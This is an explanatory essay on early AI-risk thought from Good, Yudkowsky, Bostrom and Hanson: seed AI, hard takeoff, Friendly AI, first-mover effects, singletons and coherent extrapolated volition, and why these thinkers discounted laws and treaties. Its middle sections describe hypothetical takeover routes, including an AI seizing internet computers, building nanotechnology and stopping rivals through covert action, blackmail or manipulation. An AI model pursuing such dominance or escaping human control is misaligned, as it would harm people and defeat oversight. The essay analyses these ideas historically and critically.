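# Why early AI-risk thinkers neglected governance, and why they changed their minds

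## What did early AI-risk thinkers expect to happen?

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, norms and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Examples include a licensing law for powerful AI systems, a treaty between states, and a custom among laboratories of testing systems before release. AI safety, or alignment, is the separate attempt to build a machine with good goals, although the two often concern the same dangers.

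Many people who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe now work on governance, but most of their predecessors did not. From about 2000 to the early 2010s, a small circle of writers and researchers, many of whom knew one another from internet mailing lists, thought at length about machines that surpass human beings but gave little attention to laws and treaties. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were at the centre of this circle. The Singularity Institute began in the United States in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. FHI was a research group at Oxford University, and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom became its founding director in 2005. Bostrom had been on the same mailing lists since the mid-1990s. His idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency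 at the top, later filled part of the role that one might expect international agreement to play.

What these people thought about governance depended on what they thought was coming, and the oldest part of that picture dates from 1965.

### The intelligence explosion and seed AI

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion".

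Suppose that a team takes two years to write a program that is slightly better than the team at writing such programs. If the program writes its successor in one year, the successor writes the next in six months, and the time keeps halving, then every later generation arrives within four years of the start (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). But if the easy improvements run out and each new one is harder to find, the steps get longer and there is no intelligence explosion.

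B. V. Bowden argued on British television in August 1962 that nobody should bother to build a machine as clever as a person, because people can produce human brains far more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. This was a guess, but if it was right, machines would not stay at the human level for long.

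Irving John Good was hopeful about the outcome. In a quotation collected on organism.earth, he claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge included that condition when he quoted the passage in his essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

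Good's argument doesn't require a small team or cheap hardware, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The idea that a small project could be enough came later, with the "seed AI" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, credits him with the term and defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Good's intelligence explosion starts once people have built a machine cleverer than themselves, but a seed AI can start out much less intelligent than its programmers, so they have far less to build.

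An optimising compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into efficient instructions for a computer, can process its own code and come out faster, but it still applies the same tricks, so a second pass gains little. A seed AI would get better at finding improvements with each pass. In 1998 a correspondent on the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for such ideas, objected that human beings had been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years, largely through their social organisation, without any explosion. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that the structure was different because evolution ("B") optimises people ("A"), while a seed AI ("C") optimises itself. This is a fair description of the loop, but it doesn't show how fast the loop would run.

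"Smarter" had a fairly specific meaning in these discussions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the Institute, used Yudkowsky's measure, which divides an agent's ability to steer the world towards what it prefers, across many different fields, by the resources it uses. On that measure, a superintelligence would be better than people at getting results in business, engineering and persuasion as well as in mathematics.

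### Takeoff and Friendly AI

"Takeoff" is an AI's passage from roughly human ability to being able to control the fate of civilisation. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes a soft takeoff as one in which the AI improves itself over years or decades. Progress may be slow because the learning method demands more computing than the hardware can supply, or because the AI needs feedback from the world that arrives only in real time. An AI that could learn medicine only by running clinical trials, for instance, would have to wait to see whether patients got better or worse, and society could watch it learn. A hard takeoff is a jump from about human level to far beyond it in days or weeks.

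"Hard takeoff" now usually means a fast one, but Yudkowsky's early definition did not specify a speed. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that a hard takeoff means the AI "has begun climbing a self-improvement curve" that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. Such a climb could in principle be slow. The important part of this definition is that the programmers have stopped contributing and perhaps lost their chance to correct anything.

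This led to the last of the basic ideas, Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the Institute's first big treatise, describes at length the design features that a benevolent AI would need. Keeping the goals good is the hard part, because an AI that rewrites its own code could also rewrite its goals, and it would rewrite itself many times with nobody checking.

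Yudkowsky later used a thought experiment on his personal website to explain why he thought goals could survive self-modification. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he could foresee the killings and would not want them. By the same logic, a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original motives. A mind with bad motives would likewise refuse a pill that made it kind, so the goals had to be right from the beginning. Yudkowsky told the mailing list in 2001 that by the time a hard takeoff started, "you should be FINISHED with Friendly AI".

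### The Singularity Institute and its plan

Yudkowsky, who never attended college, was twenty when he co-founded the Singularity Institute. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan calls him a stubbornly original theorist with "the arrogance of the autodidact". In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, Yudkowsky discussed founding an organisation with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The three founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

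"Singularity" in the name meant the technological creation of intelligence greater than human, which the founders wanted to bring about. Yudkowsky had already published a strategy for doing so, which he announced to a mailing list on 1 January 2000 (Yudkowsky 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*). Under his plan, open-source development, in which anyone may read and improve the code, would start an AI industry, and the target date was 2010 if work began soon.

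In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated that at then-current rates, advanced nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, would arrive in about 2010 and AI in about 2020. He expected nanotechnological weapons to kill most and perhaps all of the people on Earth. AI therefore had to arrive first, which meant speeding it up by ten years. He doubted that a private effort could do this, because he thought a mind was "simply too complex" for any one project with a realistic budget.

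So he wanted to spread the work among many people, as the builders of Linux and the Web had done. Volunteers would write a new programming language, Flare, and a general AI toolkit, Aicore, whose first commercial use would be helping programmers find bugs. Companies would adopt and improve the toolkit because it saved them money. After some years, a dedicated project could use the industry's accumulated code and experience to build the seed AI itself, which he called Elisson.

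Within months Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In a note at the top of the version he last modified in April 2001, he wrote that much of the text had become obsolete since the Institute was founded. Starting an industry might be unnecessary, the Institute had no current plan to work in the open, and the long sequence of technologies had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI developed by "a private research team". He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might need fewer resources than he had thought, and kept the old plan as a fallback. He cited his own design essay, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*, as support, but no working program.

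In *Re: question for the singularity institute people* (2001), Yudkowsky described a "closed-source project" in which a volunteer might handle some well-defined piece at the edge, but the core would need continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team. The plan of January 2000 had called for the project to grow by adding strangers, which a project like this can't do.

Yudkowsky declares on his website that everything he produced in 2002 or earlier is "completely obsolete", so the details of Flare or Aicore should not be read as his settled view. But he still writes on the same page that the first self-improving mind might decide the future of all intelligence that originates on Earth. The idea of an in-house team lasted too. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a post from before the Institute changed its name in 2013, describes hosting such a team as a key part of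 the Institute's strategy, though its writer did not think this was obviously the right final step.

### The small-team scenario

The small-team scenario, as one can call it, combined four expectations: few people, little hardware, a sudden jump, and little warning to outsiders. Yudkowsky held the strongest version. Others on the same lists, including the economist Robin Hanson, expected something slower. The plan of January 2000, which involved an open-source industry, already included the sudden jump and the lack of warning, so the later change of plan mainly affected how many people would be involved along the way.

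In 2000, Yudkowsky expected to start with two programmers, including himself. His best guess was that $100,000 would get the work going and $300,000 would sustain it for three years. He thought two programmers were unlikely to reach the Singularity. With a major sponsor, the staff might grow to a couple of dozen, and he thought that level of funding would probably be enough to get there, given unlimited time.

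Yudkowsky considered three possibilities for the hardware the team would need when Elisson showed real promise. The machines might already be in the Institute's basement; the Institute might have to rent them "for a few days and a couple of million bucks"; or they might not exist yet, and the team would continue its research until a better supercomputer appeared. "Little" therefore means an amount that a small charity with a rich donor could pay for once, and Yudkowsky was not certain even of that, since he allowed for the third possibility. He had earlier planned to run the final program across thousands of computers on the internet, but dropped the idea mainly because such a public effort would invite opposition.

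Yudkowsky expected this jump because a seed AI would improve itself. Evolution produced human intelligence by a different process, so he saw no reason for the AI to level off at the human level. He also joked that Cro-Magnons are better programmers than Neanderthals, to argue that a modest gain in general intelligence near the human level might bring a large gain in programming ability. For an AI that programs itself, this would sharply accelerate further improvement. He thought a merely human-equivalent AI improbable. If one did appear, he thought the team would have to "grit our teeth", go public and hope for the best.

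Outsiders would learn of all this very late. The Institute would rent its supercomputer quietly and, money permitting, keep a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesis machine. Yudkowsky guessed that a superintelligence could use this equipment to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or two weeks at most. Tiny machines would then spread unnoticed until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots, probably within hours. The Singularity would become public only then. Yudkowsky admitted that he was not an expert in nanotechnology. He also doubted that the idea of the Singularity could stay out of the news for long, so he meant to keep only the event and its timing secret.

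The team building the AI might get little warning of a hard takeoff. In his 2001 message, Yudkowsky divided the work into three stages: a program that modifies itself without intelligence, one that uses general intelligence to do so, and one whose skills reach human level. He thought a hard takeoff would probably come well before the AI equaled a human. He wrote that he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a takeoff, but not which of them were necessary, so he could never safely say that it wouldn't start before the team had built the next part. For the purposes of Friendly AI, he advised assuming that it could start as early as the first stage.

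## Why did a sudden breakthrough by one team make policy look useless?

Yudkowsky's 2001 advice to finish Friendly AI before a hard takeoff could begin was for programmers, and it did not explain why other worried people shouldn't work on laws and treaties. Yudkowsky (2006) gave the fullest answer in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The chapter is usually cited as Yudkowsky (2008) because the book came out that year. He had looked for earlier work to build on and, as of January 2006, found nothing major.

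One part of the chapter asks how many people have to cooperate before a plan for reducing some risk can work.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

A local strategy needs only one group with enough skill, determination and money, such as a team developing a vaccine. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing body to cooperate, such as a national legislature, a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because one person or small group that refuses can ruin it for all.

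Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, although people kept proposing them. He thought majoritarian strategies could sometimes work, but only over decades, because supporters have to build a movement, get it recognised and defeat opposing factions. They also need luck. History books make this look easier than it is because they mostly leave out the movements that failed. He advised people against attempting such a campaign unless they would devote their whole lives to it, and warned that one person's lifelong effort would not be enough. Local strategies usually looked most plausible to him, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing global politics.

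He sorted decisions about technology in the same way. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, since one laboratory can do it. Slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, since most developers have to cooperate. Stopping it usually needs everyone to agree, because one laboratory that carries on undoes the ban. He therefore wanted people to ask which technologies should come first, and how far anyone could realistically change the order.

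This rule of thumb applies to malaria as well as AI, and people do sometimes win majoritarian campaigns. The case against relying on politics for AI therefore needed a further claim about what the first powerful machine could do.

### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky argued that the right kind of strategy depends on how much harm one AI can do by itself and how much protection a Friendly AI can give.

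| Scenario | Harm from one AI | Protection from Friendly AI | What could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | A Friendly majority can protect people from an unFriendly minority | Laws and shared practice among most researchers |
| Easy local | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself | One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can fend off any number of unFriendly ones | One team builds a Friendly AI at some point |
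| First mover | The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly | The first AI past the threshold, if Friendly, can stop hostile AIs or find another way to keep humanity safe | One team gets it right before anyone else finishes |
| Impossible | One AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly AIs do | No AI is strong enough to stop people from building one AI after another | Only unanimous restraint |

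Law is useful in the majoritarian scenario. Yudkowsky compared it to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when people who broke the rules could do damage but could not end the world. Most researchers would not want to build an unFriendly AI, and they would copy whatever worked for their colleagues. Legislators could require them to publish their plans for keeping their AIs Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. Some mistakes would slip through, but a Friendly majority might be enough. The easy local scenario also depends on institutions that can reliably tell Friendly AIs from unFriendly ones and take back any power they lend.

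In both scenarios, people survive the first powerful AI even if it is a bad one. He thought this assumption came from picturing an AI as an unusually gifted human. He expected sharp jumps in ability instead, for several reasons. The distance between a village idiot and Einstein looks large to us but is tiny on the scale of possible minds. Our ancestors made a great leap in practical ability even though natural selection had acted on their genes at a roughly steady rate. An AI might suddenly acquire far more hardware, for instance by taking over computers on the internet. And self-improvement might have a critical point, like a nuclear chain reaction.

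He illustrated the critical point with two numbers. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement sets off a chain of about 1,700 (1 ÷ 0.0006) before the chain dies out. If the figure is 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,150 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds it is about 400 times what it was in the first. An inspector would have found the two programs almost identical. This calculation assumes that the figure stays fixed, though, and the figure would fall if the easy improvements ran out.

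In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a short paper from the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues acknowledged this problem of diminishing returns but still expected fast improvement. If software was the bottleneck, then by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They concluded that an AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence faster than "researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures".

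In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky described a first-mover effect, in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on "whichever mind first achieves some key threshold". In the first of his three examples, an AI passes the critical point and becomes superintelligent within weeks, while its rivals are still too weak to resist. In the second, the race is close, but "AI-1" works out how proteins fold three days before "AI-2" and develops nanotechnology six hours before it, which is long enough to shut down AI-2's research. In the third, an AI takes over the internet, keeps other AIs off it, and then stops competing projects by economic domination, covert action, blackmail or manipulation.

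His historical precedent was *Homo sapiens*. Chimpanzees are very close to us in evolutionary terms, but we developed language and technology a little earlier and ended up with all of it. This shows that a small lead can matter a great deal, but not how quickly, since our ancestors took a very long time.

If there is a first-mover effect, a single group can in principle determine the outcome, because someone has to get Friendly AI right only once. But that group has to succeed at the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky's position was that "the first AI must be Friendly."

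A first-mover effect doesn't quite show that laws are useless. Yudkowsky wrote that a majoritarian strategy works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe, but a law could still affect who comes first. Suppose a hundred teams are equally likely to finish first and only ten are careful. The chance that a careful team wins is 10%. If a law raised the number of careful teams to ninety, the chance would be 90%, and the first Friendly AI could then deal with the ten careless teams. So the effect may raise the value of a good law passed in time. To conclude that the law would be worthless, one must also assume that it would come too late, that it would require the wrong things, or that careless teams would ignore it and finish sooner. Yudkowsky had argued for the last two in 2001.

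### Could a law make an AI Friendly?

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not want Congress to pass the text into law. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were also most likely to handle the problem well. A committee would enforce whatever guidelines it found most plausible, and he thought those guidelines were wrong.

Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory design feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", usually modeled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought these proposals came from a fear that AI would rebel the way a human might. In his theory, an AI that no longer wanted to be Friendly was already a lost cause, and the features that would help it stay Friendly, such as the freedom to examine and correct its own goals, would look like loopholes to a legislator.

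Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could check compliance. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can verify that fairly easily, but can't easily verify that programmers have avoided fooling themselves about their own motives while teaching an AI its goals. Yudkowsky compared a rule against such self-deception to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in clean, separable parts. Programmers who understand the idea will do it anyway, and those who don't will write code that only looks modular. He did not believe that anyone could write a law that would both guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court verify compliance.

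He thought a review board could do some good without understanding the theory better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, as long as it was more competent than at least one leading project. But it would also interfere with all the others, and he preferred to trust the process that had put the smartest people in the lead. He also objected on ethical grounds that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process.

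These are good objections to a law that prescribes the inner design of a mind, but they have less force against simpler rules, such as the reporting duties and penalties he later allowed for in the majoritarian scenario. Even in 2001 he wanted informal outside pressure on projects, a kind of governance by custom, though he did not call it governance. People would be free to judge how well a project was doing, with the help of lists of design features, test problems and performance measures.

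His trust in the leading researchers also had a time limit. He thought that as computers got faster, building an AI would require less intelligence. The ablest people would be able to do it first, but eventually "any good hacker" might. He took this as a reason to build Friendly AI soon, but it could equally have been a reason to prepare rules for when the builders were no longer the ablest people.

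### Bans, treaties and the deck of cards

The other political option was to give up certain dangerous technologies. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed this in *Wired* in April 2000 and called it relinquishment. Yudkowsky objected to the word "we" in the proposal. He argued that humanity lacked the unity to decide such things together, or "we" could already have ended world hunger. At most, the United States and many other countries would adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep getting faster, and AI would come within reach of the countries that had refused, then of small factions, and finally of one person in a basement. He wanted anyone who thought a worldwide halt to computing progress was possible to try relinquishing nuclear weapons first, since they have few or no civilian uses.

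He also thought a failed ban could do harm. If governments outlawed AI research, the leading project would be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about Friendliness. He preferred "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology one favors. Each supporter helps a little, whereas a campaign for a law does no good until it has won enough political power.

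*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) had already given a different reason for expecting bans to fail. Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it (quoted in *Deep Dive*, a later commentary on the paper), because the economic, military and even artistic advantage was so great that any country or company that held back would lose to one that didn't.

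Vinge's argument works best if progress is gradual, so that each step brings an advantage and no single step looks fatal. It does not require a small team, a secret project or a sudden jump. It is weaker if a lethal AI appears suddenly, since nobody gains an advantage from an AI that kills its owner. A government that believed in that danger would have a reason to hold back even if its rivals did not. Yudkowsky instead doubted bans because one careless project could be enough to cause a catastrophe even if most governments cooperated.

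In 2006 he illustrated this with a pack of playing cards. Anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs, which stood for the AI that destroys humanity. If each project carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of getting through 100 projects safely would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of disaster would therefore be about 63% over 100 projects and more than 99% over 500.

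Suppose good regulation cuts each project's risk from 1% to 0.1%. A hundred projects then carry a combined risk of about 10%, a great improvement, but a thousand projects bring it back to 63%. On these assumptions, regulation gives people more time, but they are safe only when new projects stop.

The result depends on the risk per project never falling towards zero. If people learned from each project and halved the risk every time, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, the total would stay below 2% however many projects followed. It is unclear whether people would learn that quickly, but rules that force teams to share what went wrong are one way to speed up learning.

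Yudkowsky used the deck to illustrate the impossible scenario, in which no AI is ever strong enough to stop the next one. He thought humanity would be doomed in that scenario, but he considered it unlikely. He expected somebody to draw a superintelligence that could end the game, "whether it is the ace of hearts or the ace of clubs". For the same reason, he saw no use in building AIs designed to stay below some level of ability, unless they were strong enough to stop people from building AIs without that limit.

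By 2010 the wording was milder. Yudkowsky and colleagues responded to Joy's call for global restrictions by arguing that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it brings would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". This argument is closer to Vinge's than to the deck of cards, and they did not develop it further. They gave the difficulty of enforcement as a reason for the Institute's main work on Friendly AI. But they also recommended starting research on methods for international cooperation and on ways to avoid an arms race that the competitor least concerned with safety might win.

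Competition is a problem for the local strategy too, since the careful team has to beat the careless ones. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought this was manageable. He predicted that Friendly AI, though it might need great depth of understanding, would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. If the rest took ten years, a careful team of the same size would finish at most about a year late, and differences in talent or funding could easily make up for that. But nobody had tried out the theory behind this prediction. If making the AI Friendly took as long as building it, the careful team would need twice the time, and the case for relying on one team would be much weaker.

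### What if no jump came?

Yudkowsky said in the chapter that he had no precise theory to calculate from, although he thought sharp jumps were possible, likely and "the dominant probability". Because he could be wrong, he wanted a strategy that would not leave the world worse off if no jump happened. In that case, he thought, people could change course and try to make most AIs Friendly, and the technical work would still have been useful.

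He thought the opposite mistake, preparing for a slow rise and getting a sudden jump, was much worse. An AI that would stay Friendly through a jump would probably stay Friendly through a slow rise, while a plan for slow AIs could fail catastrophically in a jump. He also expected people to drift towards the slow picture, because they find it more natural and comforting.

This is an argument about a wager, and one can write it down. Let *p* be the probability of a jump, and let *a* be the chance that preparing for one saves the world if it comes. If there is no jump, let *b* be the chance that a political campaign succeeds when it starts early, and *c* the chance that it succeeds when it starts late, after people have worked on the sudden case first. Assume that the early campaign does nothing in a jump. Then preparing for the jump is the better choice if

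*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × (*b* − *c*).

If switching late does no harm, *b* equals *c*, the right-hand side is zero, and preparing for the jump is better however unlikely the jump is. If switching late does some harm, the answer depends on the numbers. Suppose *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.4, which are invented values. With an 80% chance of a jump, the left-hand side is 0.08 and the right-hand side is 0.04, so preparing for the jump is better. With a 50% chance, they are 0.05 and 0.10, so the political campaign is better.

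The chapter says that majoritarian strategies take decades, which suggests that switching to one late is a serious setback. A movement that begins once everyone can see AI rising slowly has already lost some of those decades. Technical research might help legislators know what to ask for, but it doesn't train inspectors or build trust between governments. The bridge comparison is about the design of the AI, not about institutions.

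Much of the technical preparation for a sudden breakthrough might not carry over either if AI came slowly, through techniques such as neural networks and evolutionary programming. These were two of the strongest techniques of the time, but Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times and provably keep its goals, and he considered them unsuited to this. The worst case he imagined was a mature and powerful technology that could produce an unFriendly AI but not a Friendly one, unless researchers redid thirty years of work.

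But technical work also has a long lead time. He cited research finding that people need about ten years to become outstanding in a field, and he doubted that a sudden flood of money could replace those years. A tiny institute that could do only one thing well had reason to bet on a sudden breakthrough. That bet is much harder to justify for the whole group of people worried about AI, since some of them could have started on the politics while others did the mathematics.

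### Hanson's objection

The argument so far depends on one project being able to get far ahead of the others, which Robin Hanson doubted. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself, uses them to make better tools, and plans to expand suddenly once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Then he turned to the closest real case he knew, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart.

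In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve. His team spent years on it, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, together with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, but Hanson thought the conditions were about as good as they get for a small group to pull far ahead of everyone else with a new technology. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically better at improving them.

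Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He did not think that Engelbart had missed some vital idea, and doubted that seeing modern software would have helped him much. A hypothetical project that does 1% of the useful work in its field, and gets the other 99% from everyone else, would have to become about a hundred times as productive to keep up with the field on its own.

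Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's case lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output turns into its own input. A mouse helps an engineer edit a program faster but doesn't make the engineer better at thinking of programs, whereas a seed AI was supposed to improve its own ability to think of them. He believed that human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't because of recursivity and cumulative advantage, in which early wins help in later rounds. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and did not see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

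Neither of them could have settled this in 2008. Engelbart is a single case, and his tools didn't change his team's brains, so his failure is weak evidence about a machine that could change its own brain. Nobody had built the machine Yudkowsky was describing.

The answer matters for policy because Hanson's picture comes close to the majoritarian scenario, with many projects at a similar level and none able to overwhelm the others. He also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Information leaks, common standards, antitrust action and deals in which firms own shares in one another all narrow the gap. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added to it. He said other people often concentrated on factors such as trust-busting, which depends on effective monitoring and enforcement, and binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture. He gave most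 of his own attention to recursivity. In his 2006 chapter he had written that people can no more decide whether one defector can destroy everyone than they can decide the speed of light. Hanson advised people who feared a single dominant winner to promote whatever kept the competitors close together, and governments can change some of the items on his list.

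## How did a "singleton" take the place of international agreement?

Hanson's advice was for people who feared that one winner would dominate everyone else. Three years earlier, in *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had considered what a single dominant power might be good for. He described a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Governments could create one by agreement, and a project with a big enough lead in AI could create one without anyone else's consent. To people who expected a sudden breakthrough by a small team, the second route looked much quicker.

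### What a singleton is

Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He defined the agency at the top as one that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also included a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that nobody else was strong enough to thwart it, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Even a moral code could qualify. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, then once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, the remaining people gain by joining, and the code may spread everywhere.

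He thought a singleton could leave its inhabitants to pursue their own goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and that a superintelligent one might only guarantee security in the background.

What these arrangements share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Suppose that two states can each race for a weapon or hold back, and that "your" state scores the outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented):

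| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Your state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Your state races | 4 | 1 |

Each state scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 when they could have scored 3 by holding back. If somebody could fine a state two points for racing, racing alone would score 2 and racing together would score −1, so each state would do better by holding back. Either a treaty organisation or a superintelligence could collect the fine.

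Bostrom's other examples were a race to colonise space that would burn up shared resources, evolutionary pressures with dreadful results, and extreme inequality. In the last case, one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the wealth. He noted that such a winner might itself become a singleton, and that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally. So one of his reasons for wanting a singleton was also a reason not to let the winner of a race create it.

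He acknowledged the dangers. A state that ruins its economy may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors, or copy what worked elsewhere. A bad singleton has no neighbours to push it to improve, so "all the eggs are in one basket". Surveillance and mind control might also let it last for ever. And trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and risky for a nation while others still had significant power.

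Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His historical evidence was the growth of political organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. This is fairly weak evidence, because political units can keep growing without ever merging into one.

### The slow route and the quick one

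Bostrom described two routes to a singleton without saying which would be faster. Support for a singleton might build gradually as global problems became more obvious, and a catastrophe might speed this up, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Alternatively, one agency might make a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and use its superiority to keep others from catching up.

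Anyone who accepted the small-team scenario had little reason to prefer international agreement to a singleton. Yudkowsky thought that political movements took decades but that an AI might become superintelligent within weeks. Waiting for a catastrophe to persuade governments would not help if the catastrophe was an unFriendly AI that killed everyone.

LessWrong's *Singleton* entry includes among its examples an AI that has gone through an intelligence explosion and a Friendly AI that prevents unFriendly ones. The only world government it mentions is one "armed with mind control and social surveillance technologies". It leaves out Bostrom's example of a democratic world republic.

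The comparison was also somewhat unfair to treaties. A singleton must be able to defeat every threat to its supremacy, but an agreement to inspect or ban one dangerous technology needs much less power. The states that sign it can keep their armies and taxes, and can go on disagreeing about other matters. An inspection agency looks difficult to create, but more achievable than a world government, which looks close to hopeless as an alternative to a dominant AI.

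### Whose values?

A team that builds a singleton in a basement has to decide whose wishes count without the bargaining that governments do when they negotiate a treaty. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the AI should work out the answer.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to all of humankind. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

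Under Yudkowsky's rules, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and blocking an action would be easier than winning support for one. Two days after writing the rules, he decided that they might not belong in the AI's starting program, because a requirement to compromise is hard to remove once it is there. He left them in the essay to show that he was still working on the problem.

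CEV was only a starting point. The AI would work out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a legislature, a constitution, another kind of AI or nothing at all.

Yudkowsky wanted to design a superintelligence that people would have no motive to fight over. He thought the programmers deserved no bigger vote than anyone else, and he tested this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were brilliant, cautious and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice that could correct even his deepest errors. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, and would then see that they should do the same. He admitted that he did not know whether two real projects, both cautious enough to reason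 like this, would still find something to fight over.

He regarded most argument about what CEV would decide as a distraction from the technical work. Anyone who wanted to speculate about it on his mailing list had to donate to the Singularity Institute first: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. People could still point out problems for free.

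CEV is a weak substitute for politics because nobody has to agree to it. Both CEV and a treaty could be unfair, but a government can refuse to sign a treaty. Yudkowsky wrote that one shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought an AI might be different, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle in other people's lives. But before anyone switched the AI on, the public would have only the programmers' word that it would extrapolate well, which puts the programmers in much the same position as the politician.

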